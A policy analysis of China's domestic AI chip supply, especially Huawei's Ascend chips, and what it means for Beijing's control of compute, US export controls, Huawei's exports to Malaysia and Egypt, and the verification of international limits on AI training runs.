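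The CAC published no proof that the H20 contained such functions. The summons came two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and it gave Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei. The summons is therefore better evidence of Beijing's attitude than of what the chip contains. Chinese officials clearly don't want a foreign government to be able to locate or disable China's computers, but they have not said that they would object to the same functions under their own control.

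Domestic production would make such functions easier for Beijing to introduce. It could order Huawei or Cambricon to add a meter that counts a chip's operations, or a lock that stops the chip from running without a valid licence. Nvidia would have to consider the US government and its customers elsewhere before agreeing to anything similar. No published Chinese rule requires these functions, and Ansari says chip-level metering still needs research. Ansari cites one estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. On that estimate, if Huawei started in 2027, widespread use would come between about 2032 and 2035.

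A government that could inspect every computation would also gain enormous power over people and companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that controls inside chips would be, at best, a security weakness required by the state and, at worst, a backdoor for monitoring all AI computing. Such controls would also hurt Huawei's exports, because foreign customers could raise the same objection to its chips that the CAC raised to Nvidia's.

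### Does domestic supply make control easier?

The case for easier control is strongest for new chips. Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI computing power, it depends on a few factories, and a handful of companies buy much of what the other designers sell. Officials could get a fairly complete count of new domestic accelerators by questioning perhaps a dozen companies. They could also move a company up or down the queue for chips, which matters a great deal when buyers wait more than a year. That power would shrink if supply caught up with demand.

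But many of the chips in China are not domestic. By IDC's count, Nvidia supplied nearly half the accelerators shipped there from January 2025 to June 2026, and companies still use older Nvidia chips. Beijing has import records for the chips it licensed, so it would learn little if Huawei chips replaced these. It would learn much more if they replaced smuggled chips, which are missing from import records and which buyers have reason to leave out of their reports.

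Finished models are also much harder to control than training runs. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits in the memory of eight 910Cs. Those chips draw about 12 kilowatts, a twentieth of the threshold for MIIT's register. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes and can run on a single good gaming card. Once a developer releases open weights, people can copy the model to Nvidia, AMD or Huawei hardware in any country and modify it to remove its safeguards. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them.

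Large companies also have some room to bargain with the government that a start-up wouldn't have. Beijing could stop any of them from using a particular chip, but it wants them to build leading models and can't quickly replace them. About a year after regulators reportedly told them to cancel orders for one of Nvidia's weaker cards, several reportedly placed very large orders for a newer one.

Beijing's ability to see and control what runs on chips in data centres depends little on who made them. Xiamen's platform collects the same information about Nvidia's accelerators as about Huawei's, and the CAC can require a company to register a chatbot running on either. Beijing could already order Alibaba, Meituan and the other owners of large clusters to report all training runs above 10²⁵ operations, including those on Nvidia chips. Domestic supply would help officials check whether the companies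 had left out any recently bought Ascends.

How the information is used also depends on which agency uses it. MIIT can use Xiamen-style records to find idle chips and direct customers to them, or to see who still relies on Nvidia. The CAC could compare customer names with its list of registered chatbots, and the police could look for organisations they already suspect. A safety regulator could use the same data to find unusually large training runs and ask what testing the developer had done. China has built most of the system for industrial policy, and its rules for AI services developed mainly from controls on information. Neither gives an agency a clear duty to look for dangerous training runs.

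## What can other governments limit or verify?

When a Chinese company moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascends, the US government loses most of its influence over how that company gets and uses computing power. It can still limit how many Ascends Huawei makes, because Chinese factories lack the best chipmaking tools and enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Forecasts suggest this will remain true until about 2030, though the memory shortage should ease sooner. To verify any future agreement to limit AI training, foreign governments would need access to Chinese factories and data centres, because they can't compare China's count of its own chips with an American seller's records.

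### What the US loses when a buyer switches

A US licence to export Nvidia's H200 chips requires the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Nvidia and its server partners know what they sold, and exporters report the details to the US government before each shipment. The government can also threaten to stop the next delivery. None of this applies when Huawei sells Ascend chips to a company such as iFlytek.

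*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods the US could introduce within about a year to check on exported chips. The table lists six, with the paper's effectiveness ratings and the obstacle to using each on Ascend chips in China.

| Check | How it works | Rated effectiveness | Obstacle for Ascends in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | trace a sample of chips from maker to data centre | low | no export, so no documents |
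| On-site inspection | match serial numbers to official records | high | needs China's consent and Huawei's records |
| Random returns | owner must send back a chosen chip at short notice | high | only Huawei could demand it |
| Response delay | time a chip's replies to trusted servers | high | needs secure keys in Huawei's chips |
| Customer checks | seller looks for hidden owners behind a buyer | medium | Huawei would do the checking |
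| Cloud audits | auditor checks how much computing power each customer got | medium | Chinese cloud companies would have to admit auditors |

The US doesn't yet use random returns, response delays or cloud audits to enforce its export controls, so some of the options it is losing are ones it has never tried. The checks it does use can fail. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas with serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works.

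The threat to stop selling chips to China affects only future purchases, because chips already there keep running. It still has some force while Chinese buyers must wait more than a year for Ascends. But Beijing was already turning away most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, so it has little reason to fear losing them.

### What the US can still restrict

The US and its allies can still withhold several things that Huawei and its suppliers need. The periods in the table for foundries and HBM are inferred from Epoch AI's production forecasts, which assume the controls continue.

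| What Huawei or its suppliers can't freely buy | Effect | How long it is likely to matter | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign foundry services | weaker logic dies | until at least 2030 | Epoch AI expects Ascends to trail Nvidia's chips by three to four years until then |
| Foreign HBM | fewer chips with fast memory | strongly in 2027, less from 2028 | Epoch AI's forecasts of Chinese HBM output |
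| New chipmaking tools | slower growth in wafers and memory | perhaps until the early 2030s | Ansari's estimate for chipmaking as a whole |
| Spare parts and servicing | lower output from existing factories | unclear | depends on the factories' private stocks |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably gives the United States its best bargaining position now. China has already asked for looser HBM controls in trade talks, and Huawei could quickly use extra memory to make more chips. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Huawei will be limited less by memory and more by its weaker logic chips. An offer to sell China HBM in return for inspections would therefore be worth more to China in 2027 than in 2029.

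Restricting new tools slows a factory's growth but doesn't stop the machines it already has. Withholding spare parts could reduce output much sooner, but it would also give every Chinese factory a strong reason to find local suppliers, so the US might be able to use the threat effectively only once. The US would also need help from the Netherlands and Japan, where some of the most important toolmakers have their headquarters.

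Controls on hardware depend on few factories being able to make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips below 14 nanometres. Ansari roughly estimates that such controls can work for about as long as it would take to develop meters inside chips and put them into wide use. Counting from April 2026, that implies the controls would stop working between late 2031 and 2034. The estimate covers the whole industry, and China could overcome one restriction years before another.

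### Huawei's sales abroad

The US also claims some authority over Ascends outside China. In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned that using advanced Chinese AI chips risks breaking US export law, because Chinese firms probably developed or produced them in violation of US controls. US rules forbid anyone to buy, store, use, finance or service an item they know is involved in such a violation. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) explains that the warning applies to companies in the US and abroad.

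The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that the list is not exhaustive. The guidance covers Chinese-designed chips that reach the performance limits in US export rules. Huawei's 950 is well above the main limit, so BIS would probably apply the same presumption to it.

Malaysia may be the first test of the US guidance on Huawei's AI chips. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the country was considering Huawei's hardware as the basis for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project for control over national data. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) identifies the chip as the 910C and notes that no government had yet openly defied the guidance. At $20,000 a chip, the whole budget would buy about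 25,000 chips, but Malaysia also has to pay for the building and its other equipment.

In late October, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and asked him to include American companies in the AI project. Malaysia is now preparing two systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). The US therefore won a share of the project for its companies but did not get Huawei excluded. The Malaysian government may have worried more about its data-centre industry, which needs American licences for Nvidia chips, than about the guidance.

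Huawei has bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reports that Huawei offered 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training and another 600 chips, either the same model or the older 910B, for inference. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

On 8 September, Vodafone Business and two partners signed agreements for an Nvidia-powered data centre in Egypt with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). The deal gives Egypt an alternative to Huawei, but it doesn't show who won the government's own tender.

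These exports would be tiny. The 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid are equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, or 0.1 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of what Meituan used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. Before the Egyptian bid, Huawei had looked for foreign buyers for more than a year without a confirmed sale. In 2025 it offered only its second-best chip because it couldn't make enough 910Cs. While Chinese customers are still waiting for chips, each Ascend that Huawei exports leaves one fewer for them.

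The political effect could be larger. Adeli (2026) writes in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that the Egyptian system would support military and surveillance work and a national population database. A customer that builds such a system on Ascend chips will need Huawei for repairs, software and the next generation. Beijing would then have some of the influence over Cairo that Washington has over Nvidia's customers.

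### Declaring and counting the chips

Researchers have proposed agreements that would ban or license the largest training runs. To enforce such an agreement, inspectors would have to find out how many AI chips each country has and where they are, then check what they are being used for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. A country would declare its chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to check that they weren't moved. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately if governments granted access, but most of the other methods they examine need years of research.

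In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a worldwide registry that tracks each chip from factory to owner, and computing limits built into the hardware. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, are not ready for use, and they don't assume that governments are willing to adopt them.

If China declared its Nvidia chips, the US could compare the list with Nvidia's sales and its own export filings. But the filings add up shipments over time, so they don't show what a site has today, and they miss smuggled chips. The equivalent records for Ascend chips belong to Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and their Chinese customers. It would be hard to keep a false declaration consistent with so many companies' accounts, but the Chinese government could order the companies to make their accounts match.

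Outside estimates are too rough to verify China's AI chip output. Huawei's true output could be about 50% higher than Epoch AI's median estimate, according to Epoch's range. Inspectors would need to count chips inside the factories to get a reliable figure.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think it is technically possible to follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its data centre, because so few companies supply the industry. For example, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Huawei increasingly relies on a different small group of companies, all of them in China, so foreign inspectors could lose access to the whole chain at once.

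Wafer counts would be no more reliable for foreign inspectors than for Chinese officials. Suppose a factory starts enough wafers for 1 million dies and reports that 40 per cent of them work when 45 per cent do. It would declare only 400,000 of its 450,000 good dies, leaving 11 per cent uncounted. Inspectors could avoid this problem by recording each finished package at its final test and watching the factory destroy its rejects.

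The US would find it hard to inspect China's chip factories while keeping its export controls in place, because China would have good reasons to refuse. An inspector counting dies at SMIC would also learn which foreign machines it uses and which parts it lacks, and the US could use that information to tighten its controls. An honest account of where Huawei got its memory chips could expose the people who smuggled them. An agreement would probably have to protect this information or promise not to punish past violations.

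*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let members, including China if it joined, keep making and owning AI chips under monitoring. Countries outside the treaty could lose the right to rent chips or use AI models in member states. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved impossible, the fallback would be to ban all new AI chips. A ban would be easier to verify, but everyone would lose the ordinary uses of those chips.

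### Locating the chips

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they work well for sites of about 10 megawatts or more, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because a site of that size needs unusually large cooling equipment. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

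Huawei's higher power use makes its clusters somewhat easier to find. Satellites reliably detect sites of 10 megawatts or more. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site supports fewer than 7,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, equivalent to a little over 5,000 H100s. China's register of computing centres covers sites as small as 250 kilowatts, one-fortieth of that size. Beijing could therefore give inspectors a much better list than they could compile from satellite images, although they would need a way to find sites it had left off.

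Measuring response delays is less useful for locating domestic chips than exported ones. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Such a network could reveal that an Nvidia chip had moved from Malaysia to China. But an Ascend chip in China is already in the expected country, and inspectors would need to know which building it is in.

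The method also relies on a secret key inside each chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Huawei would presumably make the keys for its Ascend chips and could keep copies, so foreign inspectors would want to supervise how the keys are made or attach their own sealed device.

### Checking what the chips do

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre's operator explain how it used its chips and that inspectors check a sample. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 would allow only about 3 × 10²³ operations at 40 per cent utilisation, too few for a large training run. One way to confirm the operator's account is to repeat some of the work in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, but no such data centre exists yet.

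Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode that can help prove what software a chip ran, but Ansari writes that it doesn't yet work across many chips at once, and that cryptographic proof of training needs more research. Verifying what chips were used for would therefore be difficult even if China used only Nvidia chips. Measuring electricity and network traffic from outside the chip should work with any brand, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such methods cover every case.

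Another proposal from Scher and Thiergart would suit Nvidia better than Huawei. They suggest allowing fast links only within small groups of chips, 128 in their example, so that each group can run models for users but can't efficiently join a large training run. Nvidia's 72-chip rack fits within that limit, but Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix doesn't. A group of 128 Huawei 910Cs has the peak arithmetic performance of about 100 H100s, while a group of 128 Nvidia B300s has that of about 290. China would probably object unless the limit were on each group's total performance instead of its number of chips.

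If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors would continuously check that they stayed off. This works equally well on any chip. But it would hurt a country with a chip shortage, so China would have a strong interest in developing less drastic methods that work on Ascend chips.

### How accurate the count has to be

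Suppose China's declaration omitted 10 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, or 88,000 H100-equivalents. At the H100's FP16 speed and 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could perform the following number of operations in 100 days:

88,000 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 30 times the computation used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. Assuming 40 per cent is optimistic for Ascends, but even at 15 per cent the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶.

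The accuracy inspectors need depends on the limit in the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set an outright limit on training. The draft treaty sets the lowest, at 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, and the other two proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how many missing chips would be enough to reach each limit in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

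| Limit (operations) | H100-equivalents needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.3% |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 3.3% |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 33% |

A chip count with a 3 per cent error might be good enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP against chips made in a single year, but it would be useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴. A violator could also use fewer chips by running them for longer. Over a full year, 8,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Small omissions from the count in successive years would also add up.

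The limit may also have to fall over time, because as algorithms improve, a smaller run can produce an equally dangerous model. Inspectors would then need an increasingly exact count. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a ban on larger runs would have allowed them.

However, a violator also has to house the missing chips. The 88,000 H100-equivalents are slightly more than the computing power DeepSeek plans to install at one site in Inner Mongolia using at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, according to The Straits Times. If the missing chips were 910Cs, there would be about 111,000 of them, drawing more than 160 megawatts. A single site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten still can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one near the top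 of that range would be difficult.

A violator would need about 17 sites to keep each one below 10 megawatts, and would then have to train one model over much slower links between them. Ansari reported in April 2026 that start-ups had used such methods to pre-train models with up to 10 billion parameters, far smaller than China's leading models. If this kind of training improves, satellites will be less useful and an accurate chip count will matter more.

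The US would have to accept similar checks, and the chip counts would be much larger. A 10 per cent error in the count of Nvidia's 2026 output would hide about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, 26 times as many as the same percentage error for Huawei. Not all of Nvidia's chips are in the US, but Chinese negotiators would have at least as much reason as American ones to demand a precise count. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

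### Does a separate Chinese supply help or hurt?

Scher and Thiergart point out that an international agreement might be unnecessary if export controls and good security kept the most advanced AI development in the US, because domestic law could then govern it. A large Chinese supply of chips would remove that option and make withdrawal from an agreement more dangerous. A particular concern in the draft treaty is a country that joins, builds up its chip industry and then leaves. At its 2026 rate, Huawei makes 29,000 H100-equivalents in about 12 days, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations over the following 100 days. After leaving, a country that depended on Nvidia would have only the chips it already owned.

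The opposing argument is that China would be a better partner in an agreement if it could make its own chips and count them. It would have less reason to fear that the United States would suddenly cut off its supply after signing. Inspectors could watch a handful of factories instead of a network of smugglers whose customers hide their purchases. If nearly all AI chips came from American and Chinese suppliers, the two governments could together oversee most of the world's production. Large exports by Huawei would weaken this advantage by spreading the chips among more countries.

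Which of these views is right depends mostly on access to the factories. If inspectors could record every Ascend chip at its final test, domestic production would be easier to check than smuggled imports. If China gave them only a total, it could hide far more chips in a separate domestic supply than in one that passed through foreign sellers. Either way, verification requires the number of factories to stay small. Huawei's alleged network of hidden plants, if it exists, would make inspection much harder.

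Verification also depends on how many chips are already missing from reliable records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 1.12 million are in China and have no known owner. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only at the start of an agreement, and a later start leaves more to find. For now, smuggled Nvidia chips are probably as much of the problem in China as hidden Ascends, because Huawei's output is still so small.
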